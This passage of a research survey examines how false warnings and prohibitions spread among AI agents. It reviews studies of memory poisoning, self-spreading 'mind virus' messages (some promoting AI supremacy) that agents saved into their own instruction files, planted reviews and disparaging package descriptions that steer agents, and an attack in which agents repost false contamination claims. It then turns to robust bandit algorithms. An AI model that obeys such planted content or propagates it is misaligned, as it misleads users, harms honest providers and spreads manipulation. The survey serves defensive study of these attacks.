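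The protection was much weaker elsewhere. Damage from attacks on tool use with Gemma fell only from 84.4% to 56.1%. In larger teams, damage fell from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50.

The guard can also come to trust a false prohibition more. After each task, it raises its trust in all the memories the agents used if the task succeeded, and lowers it if the task failed. An agent that reads the false note about bulk export would copy the rows one at a time and finish the job, so the guard would trust the note more. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a success doesn't prove that each memory helped. Their guard also used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a task had succeeded. Without that feedback, the share of tasks solved in the simulated apps fell from 88.4% to 67.7%.

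### False beliefs in networks of agents

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how false claims spread among agents with no formal rule for admitting them. One agent promotes a false claim to five honest agents, which exchange messages, keep private notes and search a small simulated web. Honest agents that accept the claim publish articles supporting it, which the others can then find. Each of the 540 claims assigns an invented thing to a category.

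The ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims when asked about them in isolation. After ten rounds in the network, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Among the Qwen models, acceptance was lowest for mathematics (72.4%) and highest for commerce (98.1%), which fits the earlier evidence that agents resist claims they can check for themselves.

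Repetition was not essential here either, since acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing. The web's original pages did not mention the invented things, so nearly everything the agents could find about a claim came from the agent promoting it or from agents it had already convinced. Like the benchmark's reader, the agents had no true information to weigh against the false claim.

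In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because they contain an instruction to pass them on. Some were harmless, such as devotion to whales, and others harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the messages over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best. They then tested those versions in a six-agent programming team and in a chain of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings.

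| Study | Network | Spread | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 8 agents, 3 of them attackers | Without a guard, 20.6–84.4% of honest agents' final outputs drew on poison and failed | In three tests with random connections, task success fell by 3.5 to 19.5 points from the first round to the third |
| Yu and colleagues | 6 agents, 1 promoting the claim | 33.7–96.0% of honest agents accepted it by round 10 | For two models, acceptance changed by at most 0.8 points in the five rounds after the promoter stopped |
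| Papadopoulos and colleagues, team | 6 agents, 1 starting with the idea | AI supremacy spread with three of six models | Agents recorded the idea in their memory files |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain | Pairs of agents, up to 10 steps | Varied by model, from no spread to high and steady rates | Ideas survived in files, but their content often drifted |

In the chain, where an agent saved the message strongly affected whether it spread. When the message asked agents to carry out an action, agents that saved it in the file that forms part of their instructions infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that saved it in another file, mainly because they never brought the subject up. A prohibition that a system inserts into every prompt might therefore spread much further than one an agent has to look up.

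The content changed as agents restated it. For instance, a message about AI rights became a general invitation to treat other minds seriously, and it continued to spread. The versions that survived intact usually included instructions to copy them word for word. A factual lesson could change in the same way and lose the detail that the server was restarting. Each new wording would also make the copies harder to identify by comparing text.

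Warnings worked much better in one study than in the other. A short paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas made agents in the chain almost completely immune, whereas Yu and colleagues' reminder to think independently and judge the evidence lowered acceptance only from 84.4% to 79.7%. This is probably because an order to copy a message into one's own instructions is easy to recognize as suspicious, while a false fact looks like any other fact. Correcting the specific claim worked better than the reminder. A correction sent to all the honest agents reduced acceptance to 27.8%, and articles refuting the claim reduced it to 57.1%.

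Self-spreading messages also failed to take hold in a simulated social network, where agents were more distrustful and unrelated posts diluted the message. False lessons are closer to the claims that Yu and colleagues studied, because an agent only has to believe them, and they arrive through a channel that agents are supposed to trust.

### Why negative claims collect cheap support

None of these experiments measured prohibitions separately, but a claim such as "nobody has succeeded with bulk export" is especially easy to repeat, because an agent that has never tried bulk export can honestly report no success. If the export works 80% of the time, five independent attempts would all fail only about once in 3,000 times, but five agents that never tried it will always report no success. A store that counts agents rather than attempts can't distinguish five failed attempts from five agents that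 never tried.

Independent support for such a claim is also hard to get, because a second agent would have to run the export after reading a warning against it. Even then, if both agents tried during the same restart, their failures would look independent despite having the same cause. Requiring separate failures under different conditions would keep the mistaken note out, but it would also delay correct warnings. If the warning were about a command that deletes records, the second failure could destroy more of them.

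## How false warnings steer agents away from tools and services

Agents also read negative claims from outside their group. Before choosing a supplier or a software package, an agent may consult customer reviews or a catalogue of tools. Thousands of unrelated agents may read the same page, so one false warning there can turn many of them away from a good option. Anyone with an ordinary account can post one.

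Suppose agents that maintain a sales database search a public catalogue for an export tool. A reviewer claims that the leading tool corrupted a hospital's records and that its maker hid the fault. The agents choose another tool and never learn that the claim was false.

### Why one warning can outweigh many good reviews

Caution of this kind is often reasonable. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, L the loss from using the tool if it is, and d the loss from settling for the second-best tool if it isn't. The agent should avoid the tool if

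pL > (1 − p)d.

If L is 1,000 times d, the agent should stay away whenever p is above about 0.1%. But the attacker chooses how severe the invented harm is, so a warning can work even if the agent thinks it is very unlikely to be true. The calculation also assumes that the second-best tool is safe, which may be false if the attacker owns it.

A safety warning may also lead the agent to rule out a provider before comparing the options, in which case the provider's good reviews no longer matter. A complaint about price, by contrast, is weighed against the provider's strengths during the comparison.

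### Planted reviews of travel services

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, tested this with ten kinds of travel service, including diving centers, taxi drivers and food tours. For each of 500 requests, a model read a page of reviews and recommended a provider. A quarter of the reviews were planted, and they all promoted a fictitious company called LocalGems. There were three families:

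- Safety reviews described a serious hazard at the established providers, such as guides who abandoned a family in a medical emergency.
- Authority reviews reported an endorsement of LocalGems by an institution such as a tourism ministry.
- Attribute reviews compared LocalGems favorably with its rivals on concrete points such as price or the guide's expertise.

None of the reviews gave the model an instruction. The table shows how often each model named LocalGems as its main or only recommendation.

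| Model | Safety | Attribute | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

Overall, warnings worked no better than praise. The averages were 66% for safety reviews, 66% for authority reviews and 69% for attribute reviews. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model, was the only one swayed most easily by warnings.

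The warnings worked differently, usually by leading models to rule out a legitimate provider. This happened in 97% to 99% of successful safety attacks on four models and in 70% to 75% on the other two. The figure was at most 64% for authority reviews and 28% for attribute reviews, which mostly led models to keep every option and rank LocalGems first.

The attack success rate understates the damage to established providers. In a further test with three models and three services, the models ruled out a legitimate provider in 90.9% of answers but chose LocalGems in only 68.4%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 90.0% and 52.7%.

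The attack doesn't need many reviews. On a page of 120 reviews, four planted safety reviews succeeded 74% of the time and 32 succeeded 78% of the time, although one of the two models tested chose LocalGems almost every time in both cases. Security filters were little help because they look for commands. One filter let through all the safety reviews and 54% of ordinary injected instructions, while the other let through 78% and 16%. Four commercial browser agents that opened a poisoned page chose the attacker's listing in 20% to 100% of trials. The main obstacle was getting agents to read the page. When a search step chose the pages, success ranged from 1% to 57%, depending on the search method.

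### Is danger what makes the difference?

Zendel and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' training to avoid harm. As a control, they replaced the hazards with accusations of unethical conduct, which succeeded in 8.2% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the safety reviews on the same four models.

The attribute reviews count against this explanation, since they mentioned no danger and did just as well on most models. On the three models also tested with reviews that simply praised LocalGems, the praise succeeded 6.8% of the time, while the safety reviews averaged 54% and the attribute reviews 52%. Concrete comparisons may therefore matter as much as danger. The safety reviews were also written to sound as bad as possible, with helpless victims and a cover-up. A cleaner test would keep those details and change only whether anyone was in danger.

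*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a benchmark that tests web agents in a simulated online shop. Two of its attacks use a false review to make the agent cancel a purchase, one claiming that the product is hazardous and the other claiming a billing problem. Agents running GPT-5 cancelled in 94% of runs after the hazard claim and 71% after the billing claim. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash cancelled less often after the hazard claim (69%) than after the billing claim (82%). If safety warnings carry special weight, they do so only with some models.

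Some models recommend a product less often when a document contains a hidden instruction to recommend it. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds, four of them about one Edifier product, and hid such an instruction in one of the four. The share of trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 placed the product in its top two fell from 54% to 8%, and to zero when the document also contained other promotional tricks. Replacing the document with a review of another brand gave 28%, so the tampered document also weakened the effect of the three clean ones. The instruction worked as intended on GPT-4o-mini, raising the rate from 17% to 40%.

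A rival could exploit this by planting obvious manipulation in a document about a competitor. Paeng raises this possibility but does not test it with a real rival's motive or wording. The results also don't show that safety training is the cause, because the Claude and GPT models differ in many other ways, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no significant drop.

### Disparagement in a tool catalogue

A publisher in a software catalogue can attack a competitor from its own package's page. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose between two packages. In one example, the publisher of poolwarden falsely claims in its package description that a competing package, connreef, has been frozen and that poolwarden is the maintained successor. The registry's data shows that connreef was updated 14 months more recently and has 69 times as many weekly downloads, but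 the agent still installs poolwarden.

The researchers built 72 such choices from four package registries and gave them to 13 models, two of which received only 24. The false claim succeeded in 50.7% of 840 decisions. It succeeded in none of GPT-5.5's 24 choices, 41.7% of Claude Opus 5's, and 87.5% of Mistral Nemo's. A valid digital signature on the package made almost no difference, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. False claims rarely succeeded when agents chose products by a star rating they could read for themselves.

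*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also leaves it unclear whether disparaging another tool works better than self-praise. It tested malicious tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Descriptions that called the original tool deprecated succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts, and descriptions that called the new tool the best succeeded in 29 of 40. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the descriptions that called the original tool deprecated also told the agent directly which tool to use.

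### Asking who is entitled to make the claim

No registry records whether a maintainer plans to abandon a package, so a filter would struggle to determine whether poolwarden's claim is true. But the registry does know who published each entry. Louck and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the speaker has standing, meaning that it is entitled to make a claim about that subject. They write the rule as

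Admissible(s, u, p, v) = true if s = u or s ∈ Authority(p), and false otherwise.

Here s is the speaker, u the subject of the claim, p the property it concerns and v the value it gives. Authority(p) is the set of parties that the platform allows to report that property for any package. In the example, s is poolwarden, u is connreef, p is maintenance status and v is "frozen." Poolwarden is not connreef, and the registry hasn't authorized it to report on other packages' maintenance, so the claim is inadmissible. Because v doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the check doesn't depend on whether connreef really is frozen.

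A language model reads each description and extracts the claims. If an entry contains a claim about another listed package that it has no standing to make, the system deletes the sentence containing that claim and asks the agent to choose again.

Identifying the speaker to the agent is a gentler alternative, but it worked badly. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The last three rows are for the treatment applied without first checking for standing.

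| Treatment | False claims that succeeded, of 72 | Honest selections changed | Description text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher as the speaker | 72 | 6.2% | 100% |
| Also warn that descriptions are unverified | 51 | 9.3% | 100% |
| Mark the suspect sentence as one to disregard | 3 | 2.8% | 100% |
| Delete the suspect sentence | 0 | 2.6% | 85.9% |
| Delete the whole description | 0 | 21.0% | 0% |

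When the publisher was named, the agent repeated the attribution and then treated the claim as fact. Marking the sentence worked much better, but in the three cases where it failed, the agent mistook the platform's disclaimer for an official warning about the honest package.

When the system deleted sentences only from entries that failed the check, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest selections. Attackers who knew how the check worked found wordings that passed it, but these were so vague that they changed only 1.7% of decisions. Deletion was less effective on the panel of 13 models, where 10.3% of the otherwise successful attacks still led to the attacker's package. Some of those choices were the models' own mistakes, since 6.6% still led to that package after the whole description was deleted.

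The check depends on reliable identities. *npm*, the JavaScript registry used in the tests, records a publisher for every package, but *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) points out that MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a single server. MCP does not require an identity that ties a tool to its provider across servers, so an agent connected to several servers may be unable to tell who issued a warning or whose tool it concerns.

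### The true warnings it would delete

The check did little measured harm to honest entries, partly because honest publishers rarely mention competitors. It flagged only 6 of 645 ordinary pairs of entries. Three of the five flags on npm were real statements about another package, such as a claim to run faster, and deleting them changed no decisions.

The check would handle true security warnings much worse. It flagged all 72 false claims without considering whether they were false, so it should flag true claims in the same words just as reliably. A maintainer who warns that another package contains a vulnerable component makes the kind of statement the check removes. Louck and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure how many true warnings the check would suppress.

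Their remedy is to add recognized security teams to the list of authorities. That would let official warnings through, but a maintainer who discovers a flaw would still have to convince one of those teams first. Authorities also make mistakes. *MalTool* (2026) tested security scanners on harmless real-world tools, and two scanners wrongly flagged 30% to over 50% of the tools in most categories. A third, VirusTotal, flagged none of the harmless tools but missed nearly all the malicious ones. If a platform gave either of the first two scanners authority over safety claims, it would publish false warnings even without an attacker.

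Attackers can also switch from disparaging competitors to praising themselves, which the rule allows. Praise worked so well in the travel experiments that they might lose little by switching. They may not even need to make a claim about quality. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) filled a large catalogue's search results with fake tools, so that the agent never saw the real ones. The fake tools made up about 1% of the catalogue, and the attack succeeded for up to 95% of queries.

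The rule is hard to apply to reviews or to a team's shared memory. Customers don't own the hotels they review, and agents rarely own the tools they report on, so enforcing it strictly would delete nearly all of a group's negative knowledge. A better test in these cases might be whether the writer has used the tool or service. That would exclude hearsay, but not a lie from someone who had used it.

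### When the misled agent posts a warning

An agent that believes a false warning may also publish it. In one StakeBench attack, the user asks the agent to write a product review based on other customers' recent reviews. One of those reviews falsely claims that the product is contaminated and urges automated assistants to repeat the claim in their own reviews to prompt a recall.

The agents posted a negative review containing the false claims in 59 of 144 runs (41%). With GPT-5, BrowserUse did so in 2 of 36 runs and NanoBrowser in 14 of 36. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, BrowserUse did so in 21 of 36 and NanoBrowser in 22 of 36. The task made this easier because the user had asked for a review based on other people's comments instead of experience with the product. The planted review also contained an explicit instruction, unlike those in the travel experiments.

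Wang and colleagues did not test whether other agents believed the new reviews. But each one comes from a real customer's account and may use new wording, so it would look more independent than a second review by the attacker, even though neither the customer nor the agent that posted it observed the hazard.

### Why agents should still listen to warnings

Competitors have the expertise to find faults in a product and a strong motive to report them. Customers are often the first to discover a real hazard, and the first report has only a single source. An agent that ignored warnings from both groups would be hard to mislead with a false one, but it would also book the diving center with the faulty equipment. By the calculation above, that mistake can do far more harm than many needless changes of provider.

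As a compromise, Zendel and colleagues told the agent not to rule out a provider over a safety claim that lacked independent support. The agent had to treat a claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts behind it were suspiciously similar. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%, and the share of answers that ruled out a legitimate provider fell from 90.9% to 4.0%.

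The experiments included only attackers who did not adapt. An attacker who knew the rule could use more accounts and vary the wording, and agents that repost the warning would do some of that work. The instruction also delays the response to a genuine warning from one customer until a second customer gives the same warning, and the experiments did not measure how often that delay would leave someone exposed to a real hazard.

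The agents still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of cases under the new instruction, but the judge looked for these mentions in their reasoning, so the user may not have heard about it. The instruction allowed but did not require the agent to report an unverified warning. Requiring the report would let the user decide whether to call the diving center before booking, and would do little harm if the warning were false.

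## Gossip about which option is best

The agents that read false reviews chose a provider without trying any first. When an agent can instead try each piece of advice many times and count the results, researchers can prove how much harm a liar can do. These proofs are for bandit problems, in which the options are called arms.

Suppose an online shop has 25 honest servers, and for each visitor, a server chooses one of the same 100 products to show. A sale counts as a reward of 1 and no sale as 0. Each server could test all 100 products itself, or the servers could divide the testing and tell each other what sells.

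In the formulas below, K is the number of arms, T the number of rounds, n the number of honest agents and m the number of malicious ones. The gap Δ is the difference in average reward between the best arm and the next best. For simplicity, we assume that every inferior arm has the same gap. Regret is the expected total shortfall in reward over all T rounds.

### What cooperation saves

An agent working alone can use a standard method called the upper confidence bound. In round t it gives each arm k the score

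(average reward from k so far) + √(c log t / N<sub>k</sub>)

and chooses the arm with the highest score. N<sub>k</sub> is the number of times the agent has chosen k, and the constant c sets how much it explores. The second term is large for arms with few trials. It also grows slowly while the agent ignores an arm, so the agent eventually returns to arms that did badly at first. An inferior arm stops looking attractive once this term is well below Δ, which takes a number of trials of order log T/Δ². Each trial costs Δ on average, so one inferior arm costs about log T/Δ and all of them together cost about K log T/Δ.

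In 2020, Ronshee Chawla and colleagues published a cooperative algorithm that reduces this cost:

1. The algorithm gives each agent a fixed share of about K/n arms, which the agent never stops exploring. With 100 products and 25 servers, each share has four.
2. Each agent also has two free places for other arms. It applies the upper confidence bound to these six arms for a stretch of rounds called a phase. Later phases are longer.
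3. At the end of the phase, the agent asks a random neighbor for advice. The neighbor replies with the number of the arm it chose most often in that phase.
4. If the agent doesn't already have that arm, it puts it in a free place and drops whichever of the two arms there it chose less.

The agent whose share includes the best arm eventually recognizes it and recommends it to every neighbor that asks. Those neighbors recommend it to theirs, until every agent has it. From then on, each server tests five inferior products instead of 99. Regret falls to order (K/n) log T/Δ, plus the regret incurred while the recommendation spreads, which doesn't grow with T.

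The fixed shares also protect good arms. An agent can drop an arm that a neighbor recommended, but it never drops one from its own share, whatever messages it receives. The proof assumes that at least one honest agent has the best arm in its share. Otherwise the group can permanently discard the best arm, even if no agent lies.

### One malicious agent

This saving disappears if a single agent lies. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved this for an attacker that recommends arms at random. Every honest agent occasionally asks the attacker for advice and so keeps receiving inferior arms, all of which it has to test. Its regret is again of order K log T/Δ, however many honest agents there are.

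A cleverer attacker recommends whichever inferior arm the agent has tried least. The score favors little-tried arms, so the agent chooses the new arm often and may drop the best one to keep it. Vial and colleagues think this explains a jump in regret after about 60,000 rounds in one of their simulations. When agents have room for only a few options, recommending one can therefore have some of the effect of prohibiting another. The loss may not be permanent, because the agent with the best arm in its share can recommend it again.

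Vial and colleagues' remedy is to block agents that give bad advice. If a recommended arm is not the one the agent chooses most in the next phase, the agent stops asking the recommender for a while. In the version they simulated, the block lasts until the phase whose number is the square of the current one. Bad advice in phase 10 leads to a block until phase 100, and more bad advice just after that leads to a block until about phase 10,000. They compare this to Stack Exchange, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations.

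The short early blocks let honest agents recover from mistakes, and the long later ones limit how often a malicious agent can do harm. Suppose a malicious agent gives bad advice every time a block ends. Once the honest agents know the best arm, this advice can arrive at rounds T<sup>1/K</sup>, T<sup>2/K</sup>, T<sup>4/K</sup> and so on. The exponent reaches 1 after log<sub>2</sub> K doublings, or about seven for 100 arms. Before round T<sup>1/K</sup>, even testing every arm adds only about K log(T<sup>1/K</sup>)/Δ = log T/Δ to the regret. A more careful argument replaces log<sub>2</sub> K with a constant that doesn't depend on K, so total regret is of order (K/n + m) log T/Δ.

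With 25 honest servers and ten malicious agents, the main term of the proven bound equals the regret from testing 41 inferior products, compared with 99 for a server working alone and five for a group without malicious agents. The term stays below 99 with up to 29 malicious agents, more than the number of honest ones. In simulations with 25 honest agents, ten malicious ones and 100 arms, blocking cut regret to less than half that of the original cooperative algorithm.

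### When honest agents block each other

Honest agents may also give bad advice if they have too little data or know only poor arms. In the 2020 paper, blocking an honest agent by mistake does limited harm because every agent can contact every other, including the one whose share of the arms contains the best one. In a sparser network, an agent may depend on one neighbor to learn about the best arm, and blocking that neighbor by mistake can cut the agent off from that information.

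Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, constructed a network where this fails badly. The honest agents stand in a line and can ask only their immediate neighbors and one malicious agent connected to all of them. With eight honest agents, there are eight arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 in every round, arms 2 to 4 give between 0.867 and 0.933, and arms 5 to 8 give nothing. Agents 5 to 8, on the right, start with only arms that give nothing.

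In phase 256, the malicious agent recommends arm 4 to agent 6. This is good advice, since arm 4 pays 0.867 and agent 6 has nothing better. In the next phase, agent 6 asks agent 5, which honestly recommends the best arm it has, a worthless one. Agent 6 finds that this arm does much worse than arm 4 and blocks agent 5. No news from the left half can now reach agent 6. As the block ends, the malicious agent repeats the trick one place further along with a slightly better arm. Working through the construction gives this timetable:

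| Phase | Malicious agent's advice | Resulting block |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Arm 4 (pays 0.867) to agent 6 | Agent 6 blocks agent 5 until phase 66,564 |
| 66,564 | Arm 3 (pays 0.929) to agent 7 | Agent 7 blocks agent 6 until about phase 4.4 billion |
| About 4.4 billion | Arm 2 (pays 0.933) to agent 8 | Agent 8 blocks agent 7 until about phase 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

Phase j ends at round j² here, so agent 8 waits about 4 × 10<sup>38</sup> rounds for the best arm. This sequence happens only by chance, because agents choose at random whom to ask. But as n grows, the delay increases much faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected delay is still doubly exponential in n, of order exp(exp(n/3)). An ordinary rumor without blocking takes time of order n to travel along a line. Until the best arm reaches the last agent, that agent's regret grows almost in proportion to time.

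An agent that blocks a peer is making a negative claim about that peer rather than about an option. The blocks in this network are mistaken, because the blocked agents are honest and are the only route by which recommendations of the best arm can spread. The honest agents draw these false conclusions themselves. The malicious agent never criticizes anyone, and its key recommendations are better than what the recipients had.

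Like a false prohibition, a mistaken block lasts because the agent stops asking the blocked peer and so can't find out that the peer's advice has improved. The algorithm limits the damage by eventually ending every block and keeping each one private to the agent that imposed it. If agents shared their blocks and obeyed each other's, one mistake could cut a peer off from the whole group.

### Waiting until the agent is sure

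In the line network, each agent blocked its neighbor just after its own favorite arm had changed. Vial and colleagues therefore require two conditions before a block:

- The agent has chosen the recommended arm no more than a set number of times by the end of the next phase.
- The agent's own favorite arm has stayed the same for a long enough period.

Agent 6 would fail the second condition in phase 258 because it had just switched to arm 4. It would keep agent 5 as a contact and could still receive better advice later. With one choice of settings the proof allows, an agent in phase 300 may block a neighbor only if the agent's favorite has been the same since phase 10.

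This works because, if an agent has preferred the same arm for a long time, its honest neighbors have very probably asked it for advice and received that arm. They are then unlikely to settle on or recommend anything much worse, so the agent will choose the arms they recommend often enough that the first condition fails. Honest agents therefore eventually stop blocking each other, and the best arm reaches all of them in any network where the honest agents are connected.

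For honest agent i, the regret is of order

(K/n + d<sub>i</sub>) log T/Δ,

plus a term that doesn't grow with T, where d<sub>i</sub> is the number of malicious agents directly connected to i. In the shop example, a server with two malicious neighbors has a main term equal to the cost of 17 inferior products. A server with none pays for five, as if the group had no liars.

This guarantee that malicious agents harm only their direct neighbors applies only to the part of regret that grows with T. Malicious agents elsewhere can still delay the best arm from reaching agent i, which increases the part that doesn't grow with T. That part is polynomial in the size of the problem instead of doubly exponential, but it can still make up most of the regret for a long time.

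Vial and colleagues also simulated 25 honest agents and ten malicious ones in random networks, where each pair was connected with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4. As connections became rarer, the old rule went from helpful to harmful. In the sparsest networks, when attackers recommended the least-tried arms, honest agents using the old rule did worse than if they had worked alone. The refined rule beat both working alone and cooperating without blocks at every density. The old rule beat the refined one only in the complete network, where it removes malicious agents faster. The simulations used looser settings than the proof covers, because the proven ones were too cautious to be practical. In phase 300, for example, an agent's favorite needed to be stable for only about six phases.

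### Why the advice has to be testable

In these algorithms, a message can only name an arm to try. The receiver then tries it, which limits the damage from a lie and shows who told it. A message naming an arm to avoid would do neither, because the receiver would get no new results for that arm and the blocking rule would have no evidence for judging the sender.

A false ban would also lose much more reward. With a gap of 0.1 and the exploration constant from the simulations, c = 4, the standard bound on the reward lost by testing one inferior arm over a million rounds is about 2,210 units. An agent that obeyed a false ban on the best arm for that long would lose at least 100,000.

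Fixed shares could make bans less dangerous. If agents ignored every ban on the arms in their own shares, an honest agent would keep testing and recommending the best arm. But the malicious agent could repeat the ban, and the other agents would need a rule for choosing between the ban and the recommendation. The proofs by Vial and colleagues don't cover that case.

They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one trial can't do unlimited damage, and that each arm has the same fixed average reward for every agent. A command that deletes a database violates the first assumption. An export tool that works on some databases but not on others violates the second, and an agent that honestly recommends it could get blocked.

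### Good and bad reports on a billboard

Earlier work on reputation systems did let participants report bad results. *Adaptive Collaboration in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, by Awerbuch, Patt-Shamir and colleagues, describes a model in which honest players look for a good object among many, some of them bad. A player reads a shared billboard, probes an object to learn its true value, and posts the result. Malicious players can post anything, including a report that a good object is bad.

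Players in this model can deal with false negative reports by ignoring all negative reports. Suppose 10 of 1,000 objects are good and half of 100 players are dishonest. A player that probes at random needs about 100 probes on average to find a good object. A player that alternates between a random object and one endorsed by a random other player needs only about four, once the other honest players have each endorsed a good object. This holds even if every dishonest player endorses a bad one. But if players avoided any object with a negative report, the dishonest players could rule out all ten good objects with ten posts.

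Players can ignore negative reports with little harm here because each needs only one good object, and a bad one wastes only a single probe. Buyers in real marketplaces can't safely ignore every complaint, because they also use reputations to avoid participants with a bad history. *Collaboration of untrusting peers with changing interests* (Awerbuch, Patt-Shamir and colleagues, 2004) starts from sites such as eBay, where people check past reports for this purpose.

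Related problems have strong guarantees too. *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, by Awerbuch and Kleinberg, considers options whose quality can change over time. Its algorithm needs only a constant fraction of users to be honest, and it quickly reduces the average regret per honest user to any small constant. But every user communicates with all the others between choices, which is far more communication than in gossip. *Collaborative Scoring with Dishonest Participants* presents a protocol that predicts players' opinions of objects they haven't evaluated. It has to predict negative opinions too, so it can't discard them. Even so, malicious players cause no asymptotic loss of accuracy, meaning they don't make the error grow faster with the size of the problem.

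### Filtering neighbors' estimates

In some bandit algorithms, agents share their estimates of every arm's reward. A neighbor can then make a negative claim directly by reporting a low estimate for a good arm. No central server checks these estimates, so each agent filters what its neighbors send.

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm in which agents send their neighbors the average reward they have observed from each arm and the number of times they have tried it. For each arm, an agent first discards neighbors that report far fewer trials than it has made itself. It then deletes the f highest and f lowest of the remaining averages, where f is the maximum number of its neighbors that can be malicious, and combines the rest with its own average.

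Suppose an agent has observed an average of 0.79 for a good arm, and its four neighbors report 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.10. The last report is a lie. The plain average of all five numbers is 0.66, which would make the arm look worse than a rival at 0.70. With f = 1, the agent deletes 0.10 and 0.82, and the average of the rest is 0.79. A malicious neighbor could keep its report from being deleted by choosing a less extreme number, but that number would then fall between two honest ones that the agent deleted, so it couldn't distort the result much.

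The agent uses only its own data if no more than 2f neighbors pass the first filter, so its regret bound is never worse than the standard one for working alone. The honest agents as a group get a strictly better bound if each has at least 3f + 1 neighbors, which means the method tolerates slightly less than a third of each neighborhood being malicious. The agents have to know f in advance. The improvement is modest, because the main term of the bound never falls below a quarter of its value for a lone agent, however many neighbors there are.

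Zhu and colleagues note that the bounds for blocking have larger constants than the standard bound for a lone agent. So in the shop example with c = 4, the blocking bound for the equivalent of 41 inferior products is only about 17% lower than the standard bound for testing all 99 alone. Comparing two upper bounds doesn't show how the algorithms would perform, though.

Agents also resist lies better when they share only what they observed. In many earlier algorithms, an agent mixes its neighbors' estimates into its own and passes on the result. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three honest agents, one malicious agent and an arm that pays 0.5 on average. The malicious agent always reports one third. Even if the honest agents filter out the highest and lowest reports, their average estimate after the first exchange never rises above 0.458. They mix the lie into their estimates and repeat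 it to each other, so more trials never remove the bias. When agents exchange only their own averages, the honest reports become more accurate over time, so a narrower range of false reports can pass the filter.

In simulations with five agents, one of which understated the best arm and overstated the second best, agents had lower regret with the filtering algorithm than when working alone. When the connections between agents changed at random each round, the algorithm sometimes did worse than working alone, although the theory predicts a small advantage.

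Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, use a similar filter but get more benefit from large neighborhoods. Their algorithm, DeMABAR, divides the rounds into increasingly long epochs. In each epoch, neighbors share the work of trying the arms, with many trials for arms that look close to the best and only a few for those that look clearly worse. They exchange results only when an epoch ends. Each agent then discards the extreme reports and plans the next epoch. DeMABAR never eliminates an arm permanently, so a good arm with a falsely low estimate still gets some trials.

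It tolerates any share α of malicious neighbors below one half, provided the agents know α. The regret bound is of order

K log² T / ((1 − 2α) v Δ),

where v is the size of the smallest neighborhood, counting the agent itself. Dividing by v is the benefit of sharing the work. The factor 1/(1 − 2α) is the price of protection, which is 2 when a quarter of the neighbors may be malicious and 10 when 45% may be. The bound also contains log² T where a lone agent's has log T, which adds a factor of about 11 over 50,000 rounds.

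| Method | What agents send | Malicious agents allowed | Order of each honest agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | Nothing | Irrelevant | K log T/Δ |
| Gossip without blocks | Favorite arm | None | (K/n) log T/Δ |
| Original blocking rule, complete network | Favorite arm | Any number m | (K/n + m) log T/Δ |
| Refined blocking rule, connected network | Favorite arm | Any number, d<sub>i</sub> of them neighbors | (K/n + d<sub>i</sub>) log T/Δ |
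| Filter by Zhu and colleagues | Estimates for all arms, every round | At most f neighbors, with f known | K log T/Δ, with a smaller constant for the group if each agent has 3f + 1 neighbors |
| DeMABAR, by Hu and colleagues | Results for all arms, after each epoch | A known share α of neighbors, below one half | K log² T/((1 − 2α)vΔ) |

Hu and colleagues tested a lie that is close to a false prohibition. Malicious agents reported a reward of 0.1 for an arm whose reward was 0.9, and exaggerated how often they had tried it. Each honest agent had at most one malicious neighbor. DeMABAR had lower regret than the other methods, except for one without communication that did about as well. Hu and colleagues suggest the network was too small for cooperation to help, which is plausible given the extra log T in their bound.

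Both filters depend on the honest neighbors being right on average. If most of an agent's neighbors try an export tool during the same server restart, their low estimates form the majority, and the filter may delete the report from the one agent that saw the tool work. The error should fade once the server is back, because every agent still tries the tool occasionally, so its average recovers.

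## Gossip about which members have failed or misbehaved

In the bandit networks, each agent kept its blocks to itself, so a peer blocked by mistake lost only one contact. Servers in computer networks often share such judgments. When one server marks another as crashed, it notifies the rest, and they stop sending work to that server. If the message is false, a healthy server loses contact with every member that accepts it.

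The usual remedy is a right of reply. Members wait before acting on an accusation so the accused has time to answer.

### Suspicion before removal

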